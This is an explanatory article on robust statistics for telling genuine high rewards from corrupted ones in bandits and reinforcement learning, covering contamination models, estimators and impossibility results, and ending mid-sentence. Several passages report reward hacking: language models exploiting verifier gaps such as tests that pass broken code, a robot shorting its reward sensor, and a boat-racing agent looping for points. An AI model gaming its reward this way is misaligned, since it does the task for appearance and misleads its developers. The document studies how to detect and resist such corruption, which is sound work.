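# Telling real jackpots from corrupted rewards with robust statistics

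## Extreme rewards, contamination and robust estimates

Robust statistics studies estimates that stay close to the truth when some of the data are wrong. Statisticians developed it from the 1960s onward with measurement errors in mind, such as slipped decimal points and miscopied entries. Programs that learn from rewards, such as recommendation systems and language models in training, face the same problem. A reward is a number that scores the learner's last choice, and the learner favors choices that have scored well. Occasionally, a reward is far higher than the learner usually sees. It may be a jackpot, meaning a genuine reward of this size, or a corrupted reward, meaning one that does not reflect the true value of what the learner did, whatever the cause.

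### The two-machine example

Suppose one slot machine pays 1 on every pull, while a second displays 500 with probability 0.01 on each pull and 0 otherwise. If the 500s are real, a pull of the second machine is worth 500 × 0.01 = 5 on average, five times as much as a pull of the first. If the second machine never pays anything and the 500s come from a faulty sensor, a pull is worth 0. The displayed numbers alone can't distinguish these cases, however many pulls are recorded, because any given sequence of numbers has the same probability in both cases.

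In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms, which here are the machines, and sees only the reward of the arm it just chose. Its regret is the true reward it lost compared with always making the best choice. If the 500s are real, a learner that sticks to the steady machine loses 4 per pull, or 4,000 over a thousand pulls. If the sensor is faulty, a learner that sticks to the second machine loses 1 per pull, or 1,000 over the same period. The second machine is therefore the better choice if the 500s have more than a one-in-five chance of being real, but the learner has to get that probability from something other than the readings.

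Developers now train language models on rewards of this kind. The model writes an answer, a verifier (a program or another model that marks answers right or wrong) sets the reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. Verifiers make mistakes, so an unusually high score can mean that the model has found a better method or that it has found a gap in the marking, such as software tests that pass code which does not work. If training treats every high score as correct, the model will learn to use the gap, but if training discounts high scores, the model will be slow to pick up rare successes, which may be the ones the developer most wanted. Unlike a fixed table of measurements, training also has a feedback loop, because a learner that moves towards false 500s collects more of them.

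### Three models of contamination

A guarantee against bad data needs an assumption about how bad the data can get. Three such assumptions are common, and each describes an adversary that corrupts the data. The term "adversary" covers a broken sensor as well as a saboteur. Theorists assume the worst case so that the guarantee also holds for milder ones.

Huber contamination, after the Swiss statistician Peter Huber, is a random mixture:

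$$F = (1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon H$$

Here P is the true distribution, H is any distribution, and F is the distribution the learner sees. Each reading is good with probability 1 − ε and may be anything with the small probability ε, the contamination fraction (Hampel, 1973, *Robust Estimation*). *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) states that the corrupter may choose H with full knowledge of P and of the estimator. The corrupter does not see the readings actually drawn, and its false readings are independent of one another. The faulty sensor fits this model exactly, with all of P's weight on 0, all of H's weight on 500, and ε equal to 0.01.

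The strong contamination model gives the adversary much more power. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses a version in which the adversary inspects all n uncorrupted readings, then chooses up to εn of them and replaces them with arbitrary values. The learner gets the altered list and does not know which entries are false.

An adversary that can remove readings can hide real jackpots. Suppose the 500s are real and the learner records 1,000 pulls of the second machine, about ten of which show 500. An adversary with ε = 0.01 can overwrite ten entries, so it can turn most or all of the jackpots into zeros and make the machine look worthless. A Huber corrupter cannot do this because it can only add points, as Kamath (2024) notes in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*.

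Seeing the data first may matter less. Diakonikolas and Kane also describe an adversary that changes the distribution in advance, by up to ε in total probability, and this one could hide the 500s just as well without seeing any readings. How much an adversary gains from seeing the data seems to depend on the task. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* finds sharp separations between adversaries that see the sample and those that do not, for tests about a mean. For the simpler task of deciding between two given hypotheses, such as "the 500s are real" and "the 500s are false", *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that an adversary who sees the data is essentially no stronger.

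The third model drops the fraction and gives the corrupter a fixed total budget. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced it for bandit problems with cases like click fraud in mind, where a bot keeps making searches that bring up an advertisement and never clicks on it, so that a competitor's advertisement looks better. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. In each round t the learner settles on a probability for every arm, and chance draws an honest reward r_S(a) for every arm a. The adversary sees those draws, the whole history and the learner's probabilities, but not which arm the learner is about to draw. It may then change any of the rewards to new values r(a). The round costs the adversary its largest single change, and all the rounds together must stay within the budget C:

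$$\sum_{t}\max_{a}\,\bigl|r^{t}(a)-r_{S}^{t}(a)\bigr| \le C$$

Later work, including *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026), also allows a strong adversary that chooses its corruption after seeing both the arm and the uncorrupted reward. It can therefore leave most rewards unchanged and use its corruption budget only when the learner tries a rarely sampled arm. Many bandit algorithms give rewards from such arms extra weight to make up for their scarcity, so each unit of corruption does more damage there.

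A budget and a fraction describe different kinds of corruption. If the rewards of the two machines are divided by 500 to fit the 0-to-1 scale, each false jackpot uses one unit of the budget. The faulty sensor uses about 100 units over 10,000 rounds and about 10,000 over a million, so if it keeps misfiring it will eventually exceed any fixed C. A budget is better suited to a burst of fraud. It also lets the corrupter choose to act early, which Huber's model does not, and Lykouris and colleagues point out that corrupting only the first few rounds can make a standard elimination algorithm permanently discard the best arm. Bandit researchers use both models. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) lists budget results alongside more recent ones for random contamination, where a false reading can be unboundedly large.

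The papers also define regret differently. Lykouris and colleagues use the rewards as the learner received them, corruption included, while Di and Gu use the clean rewards. Under a budget C, the two measures differ by at most 2C, which hardly matters when C is small. But the difference is large with the faulty sensor. A learner that pulls only the second machine for 10,000 rounds receives about 50,000 and has no regret under the first definition. Measured in clean rewards, it has collected nothing and has a regret of 10,000, so only the clean definition fits the jackpot problem.

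### Heavy tails

A reading can also be far from the rest and still be correct. A distribution has a heavy tail when the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve, however slowly that curve decays. For example, if the probability of a reward above x is 1/x², one reward in 400 exceeds 20, compared with about two in a billion if the probability is e^(−x).

Kamath's survey treats heavy tails and contamination as separate problems with separate goals. With contamination, somebody has modified a fraction of the data, and the aim is an error bounded in terms of that fraction. With heavy tails, every reading is genuine, and the aim is an estimate that is rarely far off because of an unlucky sample. Kamath also shows that much the same algorithms work for both, which helps a statistician more than a learner that needs to know which problem it has. Strictly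 speaking, the second machine has no heavy tail, since its readings never exceed 500, but it is awkward in the same way because, when the 500s are real, one reading in a hundred accounts for the entire mean.

### M-estimators and the influence function

The mean of some readings x₁, …, xₙ is the number T that makes the sum of the squared distances (xᵢ − T)² as small as possible. An M-estimator keeps this recipe and allows a different loss ρ in place of the square. It minimises the sum of ρ(xᵢ − T), and where ρ has a derivative ψ that comes to solving

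$$\sum_{i}\psi(x_i-T)=0$$

The function ψ gives how strongly a reading pushes the estimate, depending on the distance between them. For the mean, ψ(t) is t (up to a constant factor), so a reading 500 away has 500 times the force of a reading 1 away. For the median, the loss is the distance |t| and ψ is +1 or −1, so a reading above the estimate pushes it up with the same force whether it lies 1 away or 500. Other choices fall between these two. The best known, Huber's, follows the mean for nearby readings and caps the force beyond a cutoff.

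The influence function, or influence curve, makes the same idea precise for any estimator, M-type or not. Mix a tiny share ε of readings at the value x into a distribution F, see how far the estimate T moves, and divide by ε:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{T\bigl((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\delta_x\bigr)-T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

The symbol δₓ stands for a distribution with all its weight at x. Hampel notes that the influence function of an M-estimator is a multiple of ψ, so the choice of ψ directly determines how much an extreme reading can affect the estimate.

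In the faulty sensor example, the correct readings are all 0, so a reading of 500 has an influence of 500 on the mean. Multiplying that by a contamination fraction of 0.01 gives 5, which is the second machine's entire apparent value. The median of the same readings stays at 0. Multiplying influence by the contamination fraction gives the exact shift in the mean, but only an approximate shift for most other estimators.

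### The breakdown point

The influence function describes the effect of small amounts of contamination. For large amounts, the usual measure is the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad readings that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, define it for a finite list of n readings as k/n, where k is the smallest number of readings that, if changed to arbitrary values, can move the estimate without limit.

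| Readings replaced by 500 | The list | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 5 |
| one | 3, 4, 5, 6, 500 | 103.6 | 5 |
| two | 3, 4, 5, 500, 500 | 202.4 | 5 |
| three | 3, 4, 500, 500, 500 | 301.4 | 500 |

One bad reading already controls the mean. Put five million in place of the 500 and the mean passes a million. The median holds out against two bad readings wherever they land, because the middle value of the five then always lies between 3 and 7, and it gives way at three. So the breakdown point is 1/5 for the mean and 3/5 for the median. With n readings the mean's figure is 1/n, which shrinks to 0 as the list grows, and the median's comes down to 1/2. Those limits are the values that textbooks quote. (Some writers, Kamath among them, count the largest share an estimate can tolerate, which for five readings gives 0 and 2/5 and in the long run the same limits.)

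One half is also the highest possible breakdown point for any estimator that shifts by the same amount as its data. Davies and Gather illustrate this with six readings, three of which are 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3 and the other three the same values plus a huge number, so either half could be the uncorrupted one. An M-estimator's breakdown point depends in large part on the shape of ψ. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that an M-estimator with a symmetric loss and a bounded, nondecreasing ψ reaches 1/2.

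The breakdown point is a crude guide for rewards because it counts only unbounded errors. Davies and Gather observe that prior knowledge of the range of possible values can raise the breakdown point to 1, and many rewards have a known range. The second machine's readings always lie between 0 and 500, so corrupting 1 per cent of them can move the mean by at most 5. That error doesn't count as breakdown, but it is large enough to make the learner choose the wrong machine. The median is 0 whether the sensor is faulty or the jackpots are real, which is correct in the first case but 5 too low in the second.

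### Early history

Huber's *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (2002) traces the subject to a 1960 paper by Tukey, who was apparently the first to see how sensitive some standard methods are to tiny departures from their assumptions. Tukey mixed normally distributed readings with a small share from a normal distribution three times as wide. According to Hampel's survey, a share of 10 per cent lowers the efficiency of the mean to about 70 per cent. A share of only 0.18 per cent makes the standard deviation a worse measure of spread than the average distance from the mean, a method that textbooks had dismissed as inefficient.

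Such shares were realistic. Hampel collected reports of gross errors in real data, including 8 to 12 per cent in a spot check of a clinic's medical records, and 5 per cent certain plus 2 per cent suspected in routine seismogram readings. Hampel concluded that 5 to 10 per cent wrong values were "the rule rather than the exception", so a sensor that misfires once in a hundred pulls has a low error rate by comparison.

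Huber's 1964 paper supplied the mixture model, the M-estimators and the first real theory. The influence curve and the breakdown point both come from Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalled that the breakdown point was meant to supplement the influence curve by showing how far from the assumed model the curve's linear predictions are useful. As a rule of thumb, they are very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable a little past half of it. In 1983 David Donoho and Huber published the simplified definition of the breakdown point for finite lists, which is the one applied to the five readings above. Huber later thought that this paper had helped to exaggerate the importance of high breakdown points. He called uncritical insistence on a breakdown point near 50 per cent just as foolish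 as uncritical use of a method with one below 5 per cent.

The founders of robust statistics mostly wanted to know about the bulk of the data. Hampel says so in his survey, and he names a kind of problem that robust methods do not fit, in which the members of a population really do differ enormously and the quantity wanted is the expected value. His example is incomes, which have practically no upper limit. His advice is to find a suitable model if possible, take great care over the tail, and "otherwise hope and pray". The second machine is a problem of this kind if its 500s are real.

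## What theory says cannot be learned from the rewards alone

### Two worlds with the same readings

The example of the faulty sensor and the real jackpots generalizes to any contamination fraction ε and any jackpot size M. In the first world, the true reward is always 0, and the corrupter chooses an H that always gives M. In the second world, the true reward is M with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The corrupter may choose any H, so it copies this distribution and changes nothing. In both worlds the learner sees M with probability ε and 0 otherwise, but the true mean is 0 in the first and εM in the second.

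The gap depends on how large M can be. Suppose the learner knows that the variance of the true rewards is at most σ². The first world has no variance and the second has ε(1 − ε)M², so M can go up to σ/√(ε(1 − ε)), which gives a gap of

$$\varepsilon M=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

For the second machine, M is 500 and ε is 0.01, so σ is 500 × √0.0099, or about 49.7. Multiplying this by √(0.01/0.99), about 0.1005, gives the gap of 5 in mean reward between genuine and worthless jackpots.

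An estimator turns readings into a number, so it produces the same numbers with the same probabilities in both worlds. Every number is at least 2.5 away from 0 or from 5. So any estimator misses the true mean by 2.5 or more at least half the time in at least one of the two worlds, no matter how many readings it gets.

More readings reduce the sampling error, which for an average of n readings is about σ/√n. For the second machine, this error is 5 after 100 pulls and 0.5 after 10,000. The ambiguity about the sensor stays at 5, so it is the larger problem after about the first hundred pulls. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) likewise splits its lower bound for Gaussian rewards into a part from sampling and a part from contamination.

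The gap roughly doubles if the corrupter is active in both worlds. Suppose the machine pays +M with probability ε/(1 − ε) in one world and −M with the same probability in the other, and the corrupter always adds whichever of these two outcomes the machine never produces. The learner then sees +M and −M with probability ε each in both worlds, and the true means differ by 2σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)). When ε reaches one half, one machine always pays M, the other always pays −M, and half the readings are false in each case. Neither machine has any variance, so a limit on the variance no longer restricts M. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (Chen, Sridharan and Steurer, 2024) proves that the unavoidable error also grows like √(ε/(1 − 2ε)) under strong contamination, and gives an algorithm that matches this up to a constant factor. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous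 Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) uses a similar pair of worlds to prove its lower bound for Q-learning, a standard way of learning from rewards.

### How the ambiguity grows as assumptions weaken

A learner that knows more than the variance may face less ambiguity about the mean. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) explains that, in general, contamination can hide the difference between two distributions whose total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A machine that always pays 0 and one that pays 500 once in 100 pulls are 1 per cent apart, just inside the limit of 1.01 per cent when ε is 1 per cent. The ambiguity is therefore the largest difference in means between two distributions that are this close and both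 satisfy the learner's assumptions.

If the rewards are Gaussian, the unavoidable error in estimating their mean is small. Two bell curves of the same width that are only a small fraction ε apart, such as 1 per cent, must have nearly the same center. The centers can differ by about 2.5σε, and the best possible worst-case error is half of that. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) proves this limit, which is √(π/2) × ε when σ is 1, and notes that the median attains it.

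The first construction also applies under weaker assumptions. Let s be the kth root of the average kth power of a reward's distance from its mean, so s equals σ when k is 2. If a machine pays M with probability ε, this average is about εM^k. For a given s, M can therefore be about s × ε^(−1/k), which makes the gap εM about s × ε^(1−1/k). Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound with this dependence on ε.

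The table leaves out constant factors.

| What the learner knows about the true rewards | Order of the ambiguity | ε = 1% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with standard deviation σ | σε | 0.01σ | 0.1σ |
| Within a known range of width R | Rε | 0.01R | 0.1R |
| Tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, shape unknown | σε√log(1/ε) | 0.021σ | 0.15σ |
| Limit s on the kth moment, here k = 4 | s × ε^(1−1/k) | 0.032s | 0.18s |
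| Variance at most σ² | σ√ε | 0.1σ | 0.32σ |
| Only that a mean exists | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The third row comes from *Information theoretic limits of robust sub-Gaussian mean estimation under star-shaped constraints* (2024), which also shows that the logarithm disappears if the distribution's shape is known or the distribution is known to be symmetric. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) compares the second row with the fifth. An estimator given the range can clip every reading to it, which gives an error of order ε, while one given only the variance has an error of order √ε.

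At 1 per cent contamination, knowing only the variance is ten times worse than knowing that the rewards are Gaussian. At 10 per cent it is about three times worse. The rows use different units, though, and three of them give about 5 for the second machine, the one with real jackpots, because it satisfies all three assumptions. The range gives 500 × 0.01, the variance gives 49.7 × 0.1, and the fourth moment, for which s is about 157, gives 157 × 0.032.

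An assumption helps here only if it excludes the real jackpots. Suppose the learner knew that σ was at most 20. A machine that pays 500 with probability p has a standard deviation of about 500√p, so p could be at most 0.16 per cent and the true mean at most 0.8. The learner should then choose the steady machine, and it would know that at least five in six of the observed 500s were false. But it could conclude this only because it knew the limit on σ before the first pull. Assuming light tails amounts to assuming that large jackpots are rare, and a learner looking for jackpots has little reason to assume this.

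### What the readings still narrow down

The table describes the worst case before any data arrive. In *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, Horowitz and Manski (1992) instead take the distribution of the readings as known and work out which true means could have produced it, given an upper limit on the share of false readings. Under Huber contamination, these means form an interval. Its lower end is the average after discarding the permitted share of readings from the top of the distribution, and its upper end is the average after discarding the same share from the bottom.

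If up to 1 per cent of the second machine's readings may be false, discarding the highest 1 per cent removes every 500 and leaves a mean of 0. Discarding the lowest 1 per cent removes only zeros and leaves a mean of 5/0.99, or about 5.05. This is slightly above 5 because the corrupter may have added zeros, which would lower the observed mean. The steady machine's payoff of 1 lies between 0 and 5.05, so the readings do not show which machine is better.

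The rewards do settle the question if the learner can trust its sensor a little more. If at most 0.5 per cent of readings are false, at least half of the 500s must be real, and the interval runs from 2.51 to 5.03. The second machine is then better whatever the corrupter did. This stops being certain at a limit of about 0.8 per cent, where discarding as many 500s as the limit allows leaves a mean of exactly 1. A learner with a reliable limit on the error rate can therefore sometimes conclude that a machine gives real jackpots without inspecting any of them, because there are too many for errors to explain.

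Horowitz and Manski also treat the case where errors may depend on the true values, which they call corrupted sampling. The corrupter may then have overwritten real jackpots. If the machine's outcomes lie between 0 and 500, a 1 per cent limit on corruption allows any true mean from 0 to 10. The dependence widens the range only at the upper end, because the machine may really pay 500 twice in 100 pulls and half of those readings may have been overwritten.

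The weak point is that the limit on the error share has to come from outside the readings. Horowitz and Manski point out that without such a limit, the readings place no restriction on the true distribution. They argue that every robust method assumes a limit at least implicitly, since a breakdown point is useful only to someone who knows whether the error rate is above or below it. They also think it is more natural to report the interval than a single estimate. The slot machine example supports this, because a mean of 5 and a median of 0 both suggest a clear choice, while the interval shows that the choice is open.

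### The decision that remains

The learner still has to pull one of the machines. If it can assign a probability to the 500s being real, it can use the one-in-five threshold from the original example to choose. Otherwise it needs another rule, and the usual rules lead to different choices.

One candidate rule is to maximise the worst-case reward. The steady machine pays 1 in either world and the second may pay 0, so this rule always picks the steady machine. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) study a broad class of choices between a new policy and the status quo in which even unlimited data might not reveal the better option. They prove that maximising worst-case welfare means keeping the status quo regardless of the data. A learner following this rule would never choose a jackpot it could not fully verify.

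Another candidate is to minimise the worst-case regret. Let a be the probability of pulling the second machine. If the jackpots are real, the learner loses 4 whenever it pulls the steady machine, or 4(1 − a) on average. If they are false, it loses 1 whenever it pulls the second machine, or a on average. Raising a lowers the first loss and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

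$$4(1-a)=a,\qquad a=0.8$$

The learner picks the second machine 80 per cent of the time and loses 0.8 per pull in either world. If only some of the 500s are real, the loss is never larger than 0.8, so checking the two extreme worlds is enough to find the worst case.

This calculation, which takes the set of values that the data leave open as known and minimises the largest regret over it, is the first step of one approach described in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021). Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when the data leave enough open, infinitely many rules achieve the lowest worst-case regret, and all of them randomise for at least some data. They also find that no rule in their setting can be ruled out for being worse than another across all possible worlds. The choice between caution and a gamble on the jackpot therefore depends on the criterion that the learner's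 designer adopts.

Minimising worst-case regret offers no protection against exaggerated readings. If the second machine appears to be worth m times as much as the steady one, the rule picks it with probability 1 − 1/m. If the display changes from 500 to 50,000, m rises from 5 to 500, and the learner pulls the second machine 99.8 per cent of the time instead of 80 per cent. A corrupter who can choose the displayed number can therefore get nearly every pull by making it large enough. In this example, the learner never loses more than the 1 it could have had from the steady machine.

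### Corruption that belongs to a state

In the slot machine, each pull has its own small chance of a false reading, but many failures are more systematic. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. It also describes a program trained on a boat-racing game that learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. In both cases, the observed reward is always too high in one particular situation.

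Their model starts from a Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that acts over time. The agent is in one of finitely many states. It chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Every state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1. The corrupt-reward version adds a corruption function C, which may differ from state to state and which turns the true reward into the observed one:

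$$\hat R(s)=C_s\bigl(\dot R(s)\bigr)$$

In an uncorrupted state, C leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower, it turns every reward into 1. The agent sees only the output of C, but its regret is calculated from the true reward. Since the agent does not know which environment it is in, Everitt and colleagues judge it by its largest regret over a class of possible environments.

The first result is a no-free-lunch theorem. If the class contains every possible reward function and every possible corruption function, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

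The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. A state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r in the mirror image, and the corruption function changes to match, so every observed reward stays the same. An agent can't tell the two apart and behaves identically in both. Suppose that over t steps the agent collects a true reward of G in the original, where the best possible total is B and the worst is W. In the mirror image it collects t − G, and the best possible total is t − W. Its regret is therefore B − G in the original and G − W in the mirror image. These add up to B − W, so at least one is at least (B − W)/2. If the original is the environment with the widest spread between best and worst totals, B − W is the regret of the worst possible agent.

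If an agent can move freely between two states worth 1 and 0, the worst agent loses 1 per step, and no agent can guarantee a loss below 0.5 per step. Tossing a coin at every step already guarantees an expected loss of 0.5, so learning from the rewards does not improve the guarantee. Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because nothing connects observed rewards to true rewards in a class that allows every corruption function. The class includes environments where the worst states look best everywhere, which few designers would consider likely.

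Everitt and colleagues' second negative result is more troubling because it holds even under assumptions that favour the agent. At most a few states are corrupt, high true rewards are common, and the agent can reach every state and stay there as long as it likes. One agent they consider simply maximises observed reward. The other is Bayesian: it starts with a probability for each possible environment, updates these probabilities as it sees rewards, and maximises expected true reward, so it never seeks a high observed reward for its own sake. They prove that both agents can still come close to the largest possible regret with as few as two corrupt states.

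Suppose there are 100 states, with possible rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The Bayesian agent visits them all and settles on the state it expects to be best, given the readings. Exactly the same readings could come from an environment where that state is really worth 0.01, the state with the lowest reading is worth 1, and only those two readings are corrupt. In that environment, the agent loses 0.99 per step forever. With n such states the loss is 1 − 1/n per step, so it grows with the number of states even though a smaller share of them is corrupt.

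The agent never discovers its mistake because a state's reading is the only evidence about that state, and visiting it again produces the same reading. The paper's remedies include getting evidence about a state from elsewhere and randomising among states that look good. The theorem concerns the worst environment for a given set of initial probabilities. If those probabilities are accurate, the Bayesian agent does as well on average as any agent could. But the readings don't correct them when they are wrong, so how well the agent does depends on what the designer believed about corruption beforehand.

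Some assumptions make corrupt states identifiable. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true reward changes only gradually between neighboring states, and that corrupt states break this pattern more than uncorrupted ones do. Its algorithm ranks the states by how badly they break the pattern and marks them as corrupt, starting with the worst, until no violations remain. The paper tests the algorithm on a small grid where two corners showed a reward of 11 instead of 6. A standard learner went to a corner and collected a true reward of 48 per episode. With the algorithm, it reached the best possible value of 64, though it needed 1.8 times as many episodes as a learner that received the true rewards. The algorithm would also mark a genuine jackpot surrounded by ordinary states as corrupt, because it would break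 the pattern in the same way.

### The contamination fraction of each action

The learner needs the value of each state separately, so the contamination fraction ε that matters is the share of false readings among those that bear on one state or action. If 2 states in 100 are corrupt, every reading in those two states is false. Their ε is therefore 1, and an estimator with a breakdown point of one half fails on them even though only 2 per cent of all states are corrupt.

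Suppose a learner tries 100 actions 100 times each, and one action is worthless but always shows a reward of 500. Just 1 per cent of the 10,000 readings are false, but they include every reading for that action, so its median and any trimmed mean are also 500.

The overall contamination fraction can also understate a problem. If the sensor is faulty, a learner that pulls the steady machine 9,900 times and the second machine 100 times will see about one false jackpot in 10,000 readings. The overall contamination is 0.01 per cent, but the second machine's is still 1 per cent, and the ambiguity about its mean is still 5.

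Guarantees for learners often rely on assumptions that rule out this difficulty. In both of Maity and Mitra's Q-learning models, rewards are corrupted at random, independently of the state and action, so every action has the same ε. This may be reasonable for a noisy connection, but it is a poor description of the shower, or of a verifier that makes few mistakes on average yet passes every answer that uses one particular trick.

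### When true rewards do not vary

In one case, the readings alone are enough to identify an action's true reward exactly. This happens when the true reward never changes and each reading is false with a probability below one half. The correct readings then all show the same number and eventually form a majority, so the median equals that number. Maity and Mitra point out that this doesn't contradict their lower bound of order σ√ε, since σ is 0 when the true reward never changes.

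A small number of readings is enough when ε is small. With ε at 10 per cent and 21 readings, the median can be wrong only if at least 11 of them are false, which happens about once in 700,000 attempts.

The learner has to know beforehand that the true reward is constant. The second machine's median is 0, so if every pull has the same true value, the 500s must be errors. If the true reward can vary between pulls, the same median is compatible with a mean of 5. The errors also have to be independent from one pull to the next. Running a program through the same faulty software test 21 times produces the same wrong mark 21 times, so for that program ε is 1 and the median is wrong.

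## What robust estimators do with an extreme reward, and what it costs

To choose between machines, a learner reduces each machine's readings to one estimate. Suppose 100 pulls of the second machine show 99 zeros and one 500. The steady machine pays 1, so the learner picks the second machine if its estimate is above 1. Any estimator will lead the learner to pick one of the machines, whether or not the 500 is real.

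### Seven estimators on one list

The mean of the list is 5 and the median is 0. The trimmed mean lies between the two. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, define it by sorting the n readings from smallest to largest, dropping k from each end and averaging the rest:

$$\bar x_k=\frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k}x_{(i)}$$

A trimmed mean that drops k readings from each end is the ordinary mean when k = 0 and the median when k is as large as possible. A 5 per cent trimmed mean of 100 readings drops five from each end. The 500 is among them, so the estimate is 0. A reading dropped from the top only takes up one of the five places there, however large it is. If six bad readings are at the top, one stays in the average and can move the estimate by any amount.

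A common variant pulls extreme readings in to a cutoff instead of dropping them. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, split the readings into two halves. They sort one half, take a reading near each end as a cutoff, then clip the other half to these cutoffs and average it. A corrupter can concentrate on the half that sets the cutoffs, so Zuo (2021), in *Non-asymptotic analysis and inference for an outlyingness induced winsorized mean*, puts the variant's breakdown point at no more than 1/4 in large samples.

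The median-of-means estimator randomly splits the readings into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. In ten blocks of ten, the 500 raises one block's average to 50, the other nine stay at 0, and the median is 0. A bad reading can spoil only its own block, so a corrupter needs bad readings in half of the blocks, at least five here, to break the estimate. *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means* (2019) points out that this number is necessary but not sufficient, since five bad readings in the same block do no more harm than one.

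For Huber's estimator with cutoff β, the function ψ is

$$\psi_\beta(t)=\max\bigl(-\beta,\ \min(t,\beta)\bigr)$$

In the example, each of the 99 zeros pulls the estimate T down with force T, and the 500 pulls it up with force β, the cutoff. The forces balance when 99T = β. A cutoff of 10 gives an estimate of about 0.1, and a cutoff of 199, four times the standard deviation of the list, gives about 2. Huber's estimator equals the mean when the cutoff is 495 or more.

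Catoni's estimator, from *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010), lets the pull of a large reading keep growing, but only logarithmically. It solves

$$\sum_i\psi\bigl(\alpha(x_i-T)\bigr)=0,\qquad \psi(t)=\log\bigl(1+t+t^2/2\bigr)\ \text{ for } t\ge 0$$

with the mirror image of ψ for negative t. The number α sets the scale, so 1/α does roughly the job of a cutoff. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a formula for it. For a standard deviation of 49.7 and a 5 per cent risk of error on each side, α is about 0.0048 and the estimate is about 3.9. If the 500 became five million and α stayed the same, the mean would rise to 50,000 and Catoni's estimate to about 41.

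That is a lot of damping, but the pull is still unbounded, so a large enough reading can move the estimate any distance. Zuo therefore gives Catoni's estimator a breakdown point of 1/n, the same as the mean's. Catoni's paper allows a range of curves for ψ, and the one above is the widest and stays closest to the mean. The narrowest levels off at log 2. With the same α it gives about 1.5 for the example, and a larger extreme reading would not change that. *Concentration study of M-estimators using the influence function* (2021) traces the disagreement about whether ψ must be bounded to two ideas of what a robust estimator is. Huber wanted protection from bad readings, while Catoni wanted an estimate that would rarely be thrown far off by an unlucky sample of good readings.

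In redescending M-estimators, the pull rises, falls and finally vanishes. Tukey's biweight, a standard example, uses

$$\psi(t)=t\,\bigl(1-t^2/c^2\bigr)^2\ \text{ for } |t|<c,\qquad \psi(t)=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

A reading pulls hardest on the estimate when it is about 0.45c away. With c = 10, the estimate for the example is 0 if the calculation starts near 0. But 500 also solves the equation, because all 99 zeros are too far from it to exert any pull. Users therefore normally start from the median. The breakdown point is close to 1/2 if the good readings lie close together compared with c, and lower if they are scattered.

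This estimator can make the learner reject a machine because its real jackpot is too large. With c = 1,000, a jackpot of 500 produces an estimate of about 2.8, and the learner picks the second machine. If the jackpot were 1,100 instead, the estimate would be 0 and the learner would go back to the steady machine.

| Estimator | Pull of a very large reading | Breakdown point, 100 readings | Estimate | Machine chosen |
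|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | grows in proportion | 1/100 | 5 | second |
| Median | same as any reading above it | 50/100 | 0 | steady |
| 5% trimmed mean | none | 6/100 | 0 | steady |
| Median-of-means, ten blocks | limited to one block | 5/100 | 0 | steady |
| Huber, cutoff 10 | fixed at 10 | 50/100 | 0.1 | steady |
| Huber, cutoff 199 | fixed at 199 | 50/100 | 2.0 | second |
| Catoni | grows logarithmically | 1/100 | 3.9 | second |
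| Tukey's biweight, c = 10 | none | about 50/100 | 0 | steady |

The breakdown points do not predict the choices, since Huber's estimator has the same breakdown point in both of its rows but picks a different machine in each. A high breakdown point is also not a merit in itself. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that an estimator that ignores the data and always returns the same number has a breakdown point of 1. In four of the eight rows, the estimator gives exactly the same result as a constant estimate of 0.

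### Why resisting false jackpots means missing real ones

Take any estimator and a list of n zeros. Suppose the estimate never exceeds some bound B, whatever numbers a corrupter writes over a share ε of the list. Now consider an honest machine that pays M in a share ε of its pulls and 0 in the rest. Its readings form one of the lists the corrupter could have produced, so the estimate is at most B. The machine's average payout is εM, so

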